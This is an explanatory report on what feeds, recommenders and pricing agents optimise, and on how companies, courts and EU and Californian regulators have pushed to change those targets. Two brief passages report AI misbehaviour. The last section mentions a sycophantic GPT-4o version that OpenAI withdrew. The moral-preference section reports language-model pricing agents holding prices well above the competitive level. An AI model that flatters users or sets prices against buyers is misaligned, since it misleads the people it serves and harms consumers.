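Even an honest comparison measures only the effect of a year's changes, not the quality of the feed. If users rate a feed 4 out of 10 and a year of changes raises that to 4.1, the platform gets a good result even though the feed is still poor. A harmful change can also go unnoticed if the same year includes a larger improvement.

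Meta and Twitter have published results from holdouts that ran for years, in which some users got no advertisements or no personalised feed. These show that long experiments are practical. Moehring and colleagues also claim that having to publish the results would push firms towards better targets, but this is still a prediction.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

A ranking based on average approval favours whatever the largest group likes. Bridging-based ranking instead rewards approval from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, a feature of X in which volunteers add context to posts and rate each other's notes. X publishes the algorithm, and the basic version predicts each rating like this:

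rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The program chooses the values in its formula, including those for appeal and viewpoint, so that its predictions come as close as possible to the actual ratings. It infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without any data on who is on the political left or right. It also applies a penalty to large values, which is five times heavier for appeal than for viewpoint, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoints where it can. X shows a note if its appeal reaches about 0.40.

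Suppose raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and the baseline and leniency add up to 0.2 for everyone. Ignoring the penalty, two notes would score as follows:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| First camp: "helpful" ratings | 90 of 90 | 35 of 50 |
| Second camp: "helpful" ratings | 0 of 10 | 35 of 50 |
| Average rating | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Appeal | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Note A has the higher average, but only note B appears. For A, the program solves 0.2 + appeal + viewpoint = 1 and 0.2 + appeal − viewpoint = 0, which gives an appeal of 0.30 and a viewpoint of 0.50. Adding more supporters from the first camp would raise A's average but leave its appeal unchanged.

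A determined group could get round this by posing as members of the second camp. They would first rate other notes as that camp does, until the program assigned them its viewpoint, and then approve note A. If they made up three of the ten raters assigned to the second camp, A's appeal would rise to 0.45 and X would show it. The algorithm can also hide an accurate note that one side rejects, because it measures agreement rather than truth.

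Wojcik and colleagues, who described the system under its earlier name, Birdwatch, found that people who saw notes chosen this way were less likely to reshare the posts. They studied labels on misleading posts, which is a different task from ranking a whole feed. In the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, the ranking that favoured posts both parties would value did not by itself have a significant effect on polarisation. A feed ranked this way might also fill with uncontroversial posts, such as pictures of pets, and leave out arguments worth having.

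### Posts scored on stated values

Language models make it possible to rank posts by qualities that clicks don't measure. The designer writes down a value, breaks it into questions, has a model answer them for each post, and adds the result to the score with a positive or negative weight. In an experiment, Piccardi and colleagues moved a post far down the feed if it expressed at least four of eight hostile attitudes, which made people slightly warmer towards the other party.

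Writers who know about a cut-off like this can easily exploit it, because a post that expresses three of the attitudes keeps its place. A penalty that increased gradually would avoid the sudden jump at the cut-off.

Errors matter more when the unwanted posts are rare. Suppose 50 posts in 1,000 are hostile, and the model classifies 90 per cent of both hostile and harmless posts correctly. It will demote 45 hostile posts and 95 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the demoted posts will be harmless.

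The size of the penalty also matters, as Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, show for a feed that rewards engagement and penalises polarisation. For one user and one topic, with 0 as the neutral position, a simplified version of their target is to minimise:

(P × opinion²) + (R × recommendation²) − (E × opinion × recommendation)

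P is the weight on the penalty for extreme opinions, R the weight on the penalty for extreme recommendations, and E the weight on the reward for engagement, which is high when the recommendation matches the opinion. The penalties always outweigh the reward only if E² is less than 4 × P × R. If all three weights are 1, an opinion and a recommendation of 1 produce a net penalty of 1 point, and values of 10 produce a net penalty of 100, so the target does not favour extremes. If E is 3 and the other weights stay at 1, the same values produce net rewards of 1 and 100, so the target favours more extreme positions.

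Doubling the engagement weight therefore requires a penalty on polarisation four times as large. In the full model, people's existing beliefs also pull them back towards their starting point, so breaking the condition doesn't always cause problems. But the target may lead to unstable opinions or have no best solution. A firm that adds a small penalty to a large engagement term may get little protection from it.

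### One sale under different targets

With a seller's agent, the other party's gain can enter the target directly. Suppose a good costs a seller $40 and a buyer values it at $100, so a sale creates a surplus of $60. If the agent knows both figures and can name its price, the target determines how the two sides share the surplus:

| Target | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
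| Profit | $100 | $60 | $0 |
| Profit + 0.5 × buyer's gain | $100 | $60 | $0 |
| Profit, with a floor of $20 on the buyer's gain | $80 | $40 | $20 |
| Nash product (seller's gain × buyer's gain) | $70 | $30 | $30 |

The weight of 0.5 makes no difference, for the same reason as in the coffee machine example. Weights work better when a lower price brings in more buyers. Suppose there are many buyers, whose valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $90, and all of them face the same price. If w is the weight on their gains, the best price is:

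price = (130 − 90w) / (2 − w)

The price is $65 with no weight, about $57 with a weight of 0.5, and $40 (the seller's cost) with a weight of 1. More people buy at $57 than at $65, so total surplus also rises.

A floor protects a single buyer, but it can prevent sales that would benefit both sides. If the buyer valued the good at only $55, the agent would have to charge $35 or less, which is below cost, to leave her with $20. It would refuse to sell, and the two sides would lose a possible surplus of $15. Under the Nash product, the price would be $47.50 and both would gain.

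Both targets depend on figures that someone can misreport. A buyer who convinces the agent that she values the good at $80 instead of $100 lowers the floor-based price by $20 and the Nash price by $10. A seller who enters a false cost of $60 raises the Nash price by $10 but doesn't affect the floor-based one. The owner also has a reason to make the buyer's alternatives worse, because a better alternative lowers the Nash price.

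Neither Liang and Xu nor Keppo and colleagues gave their agents the Nash product as a target, so the case for it is mainly theoretical.

### A floor when the system is uncertain

In practice a system has to estimate what its user will gain. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) simulated an app that suggests restaurants, museums and other outings. An outing's value to the user is her enjoyment minus the burden of getting there. Ordinary recommenders mostly predict the enjoyment, so they may suggest a meal across town that is only slightly better than one nearby.

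Uğurel and Yabe tested two rules for filtering the suggestions. The first allows a suggestion only if it has at least a set probability of leaving the user no worse off than if she hadn't gone. The second allows one only if she can expect to lose little by following it instead of choosing the best outing available to her. If no suggestion passes, the app suggests nothing and the user chooses for herself.

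The simulation followed 250 travellers for 60 days and was run five times. The last column shows how many travellers did worse by following a suggestion than they would have done if the app did not exist.

| Rule | Average value of a trip | Trips with a net loss | Travellers worse off than without the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
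| Probability of no loss at least 60% | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Small expected regret | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The better of the two rules closed about half of the gap between the ordinary recommender and one with perfect knowledge. It still left nearly a third of travellers worse off, so requiring a minimum expected gain doesn't guarantee that a traveller will actually gain.

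A stricter threshold isn't always safer, because it can block good suggestions as well as bad ones. With a threshold of 90 per cent confidence, the app made no suggestions at all. This can also prevent the app from learning, because it gets feedback only when someone follows a suggestion. The travellers were simulated, and the researchers decided how they valued time and money. A real app would have to infer this from behaviour, and would face the same difficulties as feeds do.

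### Training an agent on moral preferences

Prompts can include a weight on the other side's gain, but a model may not apply it consistently. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, built a moral preference into GPT-4o through further training. They used 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The model learned to choose the action that maximised:

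(1 − k) × own expected payoff + k × own payoff if the other player acted the same way

The second term comes from Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. It differs from a weight on the other player's payoff but also favours cooperation. In the simultaneous game between the marketplace and the seller, with k set at 0.5, a player whose opponent is sure to defect scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The player therefore cooperates and earns nothing, which makes it easy to exploit.

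Lu and colleagues then had pairs of agents set prices in the standard two-seller market, where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.92. They adapted prompts from Fish and colleagues and also trained a version of the model on self-interest alone.

| Both sellers | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the extra training | $1.84 | $1.53 |
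| Trained on self-interest | $1.73 | $1.48 |
| Trained on the moral preference | $1.64 | $1.44 |

Moral training lowered prices under both prompts, but the target's formula doesn't explain why. A seller that sets its price by what it would earn if its rival charged the same will aim for the monopoly price, because "everyone" in this target means the two sellers and not the buyers. With k at 0.5, the demand formula implies an equilibrium of about $1.71 even in a single round, well above the competitive level. The agents may instead have learned something more general from the examples, such as a habit of being fair.

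More than half of the fall under the profit prompt also appeared with self-interested training, so that part didn't depend on the moral term. Each average comes from only three runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

When a moral agent faced a self-interested one under the profit prompt, the moral agent charged $1.68 and its rival $1.66. At those prices, the rival earns about $30.50 per 100 potential buyers and the moral agent about $28.50. Lu and colleagues found that the moral agent tended to settle on a price and rarely change it, which let the rival keep its price high and earn more. An owner who adopts such an agent alone may therefore earn less than the rival, while buyers still don't get a competitive price.

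### Systems that are unsure what the user wants

All these designs fix a target in advance. In an assistance game, the system's target is whatever the user wants, and only the user knows what that is. The system assigns probabilities to a range of possible targets and updates them as the user acts. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues set out a formal version in 2016, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

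A system built to satisfy its user's preferences has a reason to ask questions when it is unsure what they are. Suppose a shopping agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its user wants the lighter of two laptops and a 40 per cent chance that she wants the faster one. The right laptop is worth 10 points to her, the wrong one is worth nothing, and the effort of answering a question takes away 1 point. If the agent buys the lighter laptop straight away, its expected score is 6. If it asks first, it scores 9. Buying without asking is better only when the agent is more than 90 per cent sure which laptop she wants.

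The system must also interpret behaviour that isn't deliberate. Suppose a feed initially gives equal odds to a user valuing a certain kind of video and merely finding it hard to resist. If people click on 90 per cent of the videos they value and 60 per cent of those they merely find tempting, one click raises the probability that she values this kind from 50 to only 60 per cent. An ordinary feed might treat the click as proof. But if the designer wrongly assumed that people click on only 10 per cent of merely tempting videos, the same click would raise the system's estimate to 90 per cent. The system would then be wrongly confident that she values these videos, and would have little reason to ask her.

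Researchers have studied assistance games mainly through theory and small simulated tasks, so there is little evidence about how they would work in a large feed or shop. They suit a buyer's own agent, which can take her wishes as its whole target, better than a shop's agent, which would have to give up its owner's profit to do so. If users' tastes can change, as they do in Carroll and colleagues' simulations, the system might learn to make people want things that are easy to supply.

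### Who sets the weights, and whose welfare counts

Moehring and colleagues propose letting each platform decide how to measure long-term value, but requiring it to publish those measures and the metrics it uses to judge its product teams. Regulators could then check the platform's claims against their own user surveys, which regulators in Britain and Australia already run. Auditors would also have to check that the platform judges its teams by the metrics it publishes.

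Users could set some of the weights themselves. But few people change their settings, and the controls that platforms offer now often have little effect on the feed, so the default matters most. *Better Feeds* proposes letting adults choose a feed designed for long-term value and giving minors one automatically. A platform that didn't know what benefited minors in the long run would have to give them a feed without personalisation.

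A target that counts only users' gains leaves out everyone else the feed affects, including people who might gain if added news makes its readers less polarised. The choice of ranking can also depend on how gains are combined. Suppose one ranking gives two users gains of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. Adding the gains favours the first ranking, by 10 to 8, while multiplying them, as the Nash product does, favours the second, by 16 to 9.

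A floor raises the same problem. In the sale of the $40 good, the seller would prefer a floor of zero, and the buyer would prefer one of $60, which would bring the price down to cost. Any floor in between lets the sale go ahead and leaves the total surplus at $60, so choosing one requires judging what each side deserves.

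## What happened when companies, courts and regulators tried to change targets

Few companies have given a system a target that directly counts users' gains, but some have replaced one proxy with another. Courts and regulators have recently started to press for such changes, though most of their cases are unfinished.

### How YouTube and Facebook changed their own rankings

YouTube at first favoured the videos people were most likely to click on, which rewarded misleading titles. In 2012 it switched to watch time, and by its own account views immediately fell by about 20 per cent. YouTube could accept that loss because it no longer measured its success by views. It gave its staff a matching goal of a billion viewing hours a day, which later came up in the Los Angeles trial. Longer visits also leave more room for advertisements, so the change suited the company as well as viewers who disliked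 clickbait.

Watch time counts an hour someone regrets as much as an hour she values. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Goodrow, the executive who testified at the trial, describes how YouTube added surveys. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued" only if they give it four or five. It then predicts the ratings other viewers would have given.

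Suppose people watch video A for 10 minutes on average and video B for 6, but 30 per cent would rate A highly and 70 per cent would rate B highly. If ratings don't depend on how long people watched, A averages 3 valued minutes (minutes watched by people who would rate it highly) and B averages 4.2, so A ranks first by watch time but B ranks first by valued minutes. YouTube hasn't published how much weight it gives the surveys, so outsiders can't tell how often they change the order.

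Goodrow also reports that demoting salacious and tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. The figure comes from the company and covers one kind of video, but in this case a less sensational ranking did not reduce the company's own metric.

Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and trained a model to predict which posts they would call bad. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times report (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), describes what happened when Facebook tested demoting those posts. Strong demotion reduced objectionable content, but people also opened Facebook less often. Staff then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable content in people's feeds than the first approach but didn't reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook adopted the second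 approach.

The report doesn't give the size of the fall in visits, so nobody outside Facebook can say how much harm the company could have prevented for each visit lost. Meta later made a similar choice when it limited the revenue its anti-fraud team could cost it, but in this earlier case the acceptable loss of visits seems to have been close to zero.

### Sleep reminders on a Chinese video app

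A company can also leave the target alone and ask users to behave differently. One of China's largest short-video platforms tried this from 29 April to 6 May 2022, with short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 users whose feeds favoured these videos with 100,000 whose feeds did not. The platform assigned users to the two groups at random.

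The only change to the ranking was a small bonus added to a reminder's score between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus ended once a user had received one reminder, so it altered at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user is offered in a day. About 18 per cent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

| Measure | Campaign week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
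| Viewing between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | Still +3.6% in the eighth week |
| Total time on the app | +2.18% | +0.8 to 1.0% for six weeks, then no detectable effect |
| Watching live streams | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

A typical user spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, and 2.18 per cent of that is a little over two minutes. Luo and colleagues estimate that among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, late-night viewing rose by 93 per cent. That percentage is probably too high, because it compares their extra viewing with the average for all users, and people who can receive a reminder at 2 a.m. already watch more than average at that hour.

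Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the reminders gave the recommender new information about its users. Suppose a woman would watch half of the celebrity clips she was offered, but she has been offered only five and watched one. The system estimates her interest at 20 per cent. Other videos score 30 per cent, so it stops offering her celebrity clips and gets no more data to correct its estimate.

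The campaign then adds 15 points to the reminder's score, which lifts it to 35 and puts it in her feed. She watches it, which makes two clips watched out of six, so the estimate rises to 33 per cent. Celebrity clips now outscore the alternatives without any bonus. As she watches more of them, the estimate approaches 50 per cent. Her feed becomes more appealing and stays that way after the campaign ends.

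The platform's score counts predicted viewing time, likes and shares but not the celebrity's advice, so a video telling her to go to bed is a success if she watches it to the end. If the target had subtracted two minutes for every minute watched after 1 a.m., then given what it had found about her tastes, the system would have scored higher by keeping celebrity clips out of her feed at that hour.

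The feeds changed in ways that fit this account. Games, anime and sport made up a larger share of recommendations, while books and cars made up a smaller share. Categories that had appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment tended to gain most, and the changes lasted for the eight weeks after the experiment. Live streams, which the feed's ranking doesn't control, were unaffected.

Other evidence is weaker. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6 per cent after the campaign, while that of games rose by almost 4 per cent, which would be odd if the system had mainly detected that users liked celebrities. The score also depends on the time of day, so some of the shift might reflect what the app recommends to people who stay up later. Luo and colleagues expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates fitted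 this prediction, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers also can't rule out that the reminders made people like the app more in general.

Random assignment provides much stronger evidence that the campaign increased viewing than that the recommender's learning caused the increase. The study did not measure sleep or well-being, so it cannot rule out that people were glad to find some of the extra videos they watched. The campaign still failed to achieve its own aim, and a one-week test would not have shown how long the effect lasted.

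### The European Commission's findings on TikTok and Meta

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the risks their recommender systems create and to take effective steps against them. The Commission, the EU's executive, has recently issued three sets of preliminary findings about feeds under the DSA, so the companies can still see the evidence, reply and offer changes before any decision.

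The European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026 concerned features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, as well as recommendations. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), users can easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools, and parents need time and skill to set up its parental controls. The Commission wanted TikTok to introduce effective screen-time breaks and change its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

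In July the Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommendations less driven by engagement, according to Erkul Dayanç's *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta disagreed, and its spokesman pointed to the special accounts for teenagers that Instagram introduced in 2024 (Radio Svoboda, *Єврокомісія попередньо встановила, що соцмережі Meta «викликають звикання» й порушують закони ЄС*, in Ukrainian). Verfassungsblog's legal commentary *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the basis for the Commission's case contestable.

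The findings of 6 November 2026 address the target most directly. They concern "rabbit holes", in which TikTok shows a long run of similar videos to users who show interest in a subject such as sadness or body image. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes this as a risk to mental health, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. The Commission found that the algorithm prioritises viewing time over users' stated wish to see less of something, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*. The Commission suggested that TikTok give more weight to such wishes, test the algorithm regularly, and stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations.

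A "not interested" button can lower a video's score without changing its place in the feed. In an invented example, a sad video has a predicted viewing score of 4 and a cheerful one has a score of 1.5. If pressing the button takes 2 points off sad videos, the next sad video scores 2 and still ranks first. For the cheerful video to rank first, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5 points, or viewing time would have to count for less.

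TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, according to NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*. The DSA also entitles users to a feed that isn't personalised, but only 0.2 per cent of TikTok's users choose it, according to an unnamed official quoted in mitk.am's Armenian report *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). That figure could mean that people like the personalised feed, or that few know about the alternative.

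The European Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and has not fined the company. One part of the investigation ended in December 2025 with binding commitments, according to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026). But those commitments cover advertising transparency, not how the feed ranks videos.

### California's law on feeds for minors

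California has taken a different approach, restricting who may receive a personalised feed instead of what the feed may maximise. Rijo (2026), in *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*, sets out the main provisions of the law, Senate Bill 976, which the state passed in 2024:

- A platform may not give anyone under 18 an "addictive feed", meaning a personalised one, without a parent's verified consent.
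- It must limit such feeds to one hour a day by default, though a parent can change this.
- It must let parents make a non-personalised feed the default.

Courts had already blocked four other parts of the law in a case brought by NetChoice, a trade group. These included limits on notifications at certain hours and a requirement to hide like counts by default. TikTok, Meta and Google each sued over the law in November 2025. TikTok argues that choosing videos for each person is its own editorial speech, protected by the US constitution. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block the provisions on personalised feeds. TikTok has appealed and must comply during the appeal.

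From January 2027, platforms must also check whether their Californian users are adults. Until then, a teenager who gives a false date of birth may get the ordinary feed.

The law does not require platforms to change the formula. With a parent's consent, a platform can fill the permitted hour with the videos that hold a teenager's attention best. Without consent, it could presumably show every teenager the same popular videos, chosen for their average viewing time. That might still help, because a feed that knows nothing about a user can't use her viewing history to keep showing her more of the same kind of video. Such a feed would probably also be less engaging, as Zielnicki and colleagues estimated for Netflix.

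### Two verdicts and the RealPage settlement

In March 2026, two American juries ruled against social media companies within days of each other. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and imposed penalties of $375 million. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded the plaintiff $6 million. Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict, and both companies are appealing the Los Angeles verdict.

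Neither verdict specifies how a company should rank posts. Damages can still affect the target by making harm to users expensive, but the company decides how to respond. It might reduce the weight on viewing time, or add warnings and keep the formula. The Los Angeles award is tiny for companies of this size. It matters mainly because many other plaintiffs have similar claims, and 1,000 awards of $6 million would total $6 billion.

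The RealPage settlement, whose terms the US Justice Department announced in November 2025, deals with software more directly. RealPage may not use competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and it may not use them to estimate effects for areas smaller than a state. It must also remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts or aligned prices between competitors, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

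These terms restrict the software's information and some of its rules, but they don't set what it should maximise. The restrictions may be enough if shared data caused the higher rents that Calder-Wang and Kim found. Hiding one seller's past prices lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' simulations. However, landlords advertise many of their rents, and a program can still react to those. The German petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing software were also responding to public prices.

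| Action | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU findings on TikTok's design, February 2026 | Preliminary | Screen-time breaks, an adapted recommender |
| EU findings on Meta's design, July 2026 | Preliminary | No autoplay by default, less reliance on engagement |
| EU findings on TikTok's "rabbit holes", November 2026 | Preliminary | More weight on stated wishes, possibly none on viewing time |
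| California's SB 976 | Feed provisions in force, under appeal | Parental consent for minors' personalised feeds |
| New Mexico and Los Angeles verdicts, March 2026 | Under challenge | Money |
| RealPage settlement, November 2025 | Agreed by both sides | Limits on data and design |

### What a different target would cost

Nobody outside TikTok knows what it would lose by ignoring viewing time. The closest evidence comes from earlier experiments with much cruder changes, in which people switched to a newest-first feed or left Facebook altogether. Luo and colleagues cite these experiments and put the fall in use and engagement at roughly 20 to 50 per cent.

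A fine under the DSA can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025, which would put its maximum fine at about $11 billion. If Europe provided a fifth of its income and a new ranking cut that part by 20 per cent, the change would cost 4 per cent of turnover a year, and after 18 months the total would exceed the maximum fine. A single fine might therefore not be enough to make the company change its ranking. But the DSA also allows daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until a company complies, which in this example would make refusing more expensive than complying.

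A platform that stops rewarding viewing time may also lose users to rivals that still reward it, just as people spent more time on other sites when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts. California's law reduces this problem because it applies to rival platforms too. The Commission pursues companies case by case, although Isola (2026) argues in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the latest findings have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

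### Checking whether a target has changed

TikTok already uses "dispersion" models to counter rabbit holes. According to its 2025 risk report to the EU, these models avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that may be harmful when repeated. Isola points out that TikTok doesn't state in the report how much repetition the models allow. TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium and supports this partly with data on videos it removed for breaking its rules. But the dispersion models deal with videos that don't break the rules, so removal data can't show whether the models work. Similarly, TikTok measures how many people adopt its user controls, but not how the controls affect their feeds.

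A feed can also easily satisfy a rule about similar videos without solving the problem. If it may show no more than two videos on the same theme in every ten, it can still show two about sadness, two about isolation and two about body image.

Removing viewing time has the same weakness, because other signals carry much of the same information. TikTok's leaked formula has separate terms for how long a video plays and whether it plays at all, so deleting the first would leave the second. The system could also predict whether someone will finish a video or quickly swipe it away, both of which also measure viewing time. Even if the formula contained only likes, the model might use past viewing time to predict them. An order would have to specify whether it covers what the system predicts, the data it uses to make those predictions, or both.

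Even a precise order might change little if the company kept judging its teams on how much time people spend on the app. Suppose a team tests 50 sets of weights on likes, comments and survey answers, and launches whichever set keeps people on the app longest. The team has then chosen the weights by time spent, even though time spent isn't part of the formula.

Regulators can avoid some of these problems by measuring results. Isola argues that a measure against rabbit holes should be judged by whether users receive harmful runs of recommendations less often and for less time. A regulator could require a randomised comparison of the old and new rankings and count the harmful runs under each, without determining which signals the formula uses. It would need the company's data, since test accounts run by outsiders don't behave like real people and the company might detect them.

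### Which changes lasted

YouTube's move to watch time lasted because the company changed the formula and its measure of success at the same time. Facebook adopted the weaker demotion of "bad for the world" posts because it didn't reduce visits. Removing the angry emoji's weight also had no measurable effect on activity. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, but it did so by restoring an earlier model and didn't have to give up something it had long relied on.

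A change made for an emergency can disappear when the emergency ends. After the US election in November 2020, Facebook gave more weight to a score for the quality of news publishers, which made established outlets more prominent. It returned to its usual ranking in December. The company had always described the measure as temporary, and it would have been hard to defend as neutral in ordinary times.

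These examples overrepresent changes that cost companies little, because companies rarely publicise the ones they tested and rejected. No regulator has yet forced a company to drop a profitable signal from a large feed, so the examples also can't show how long a costly change would last under legal pressure. The TikTok changes that Qazinform lists don't include any to how the company judges its product teams, so its staff may still have a reason to look for other signals that keep people watching.
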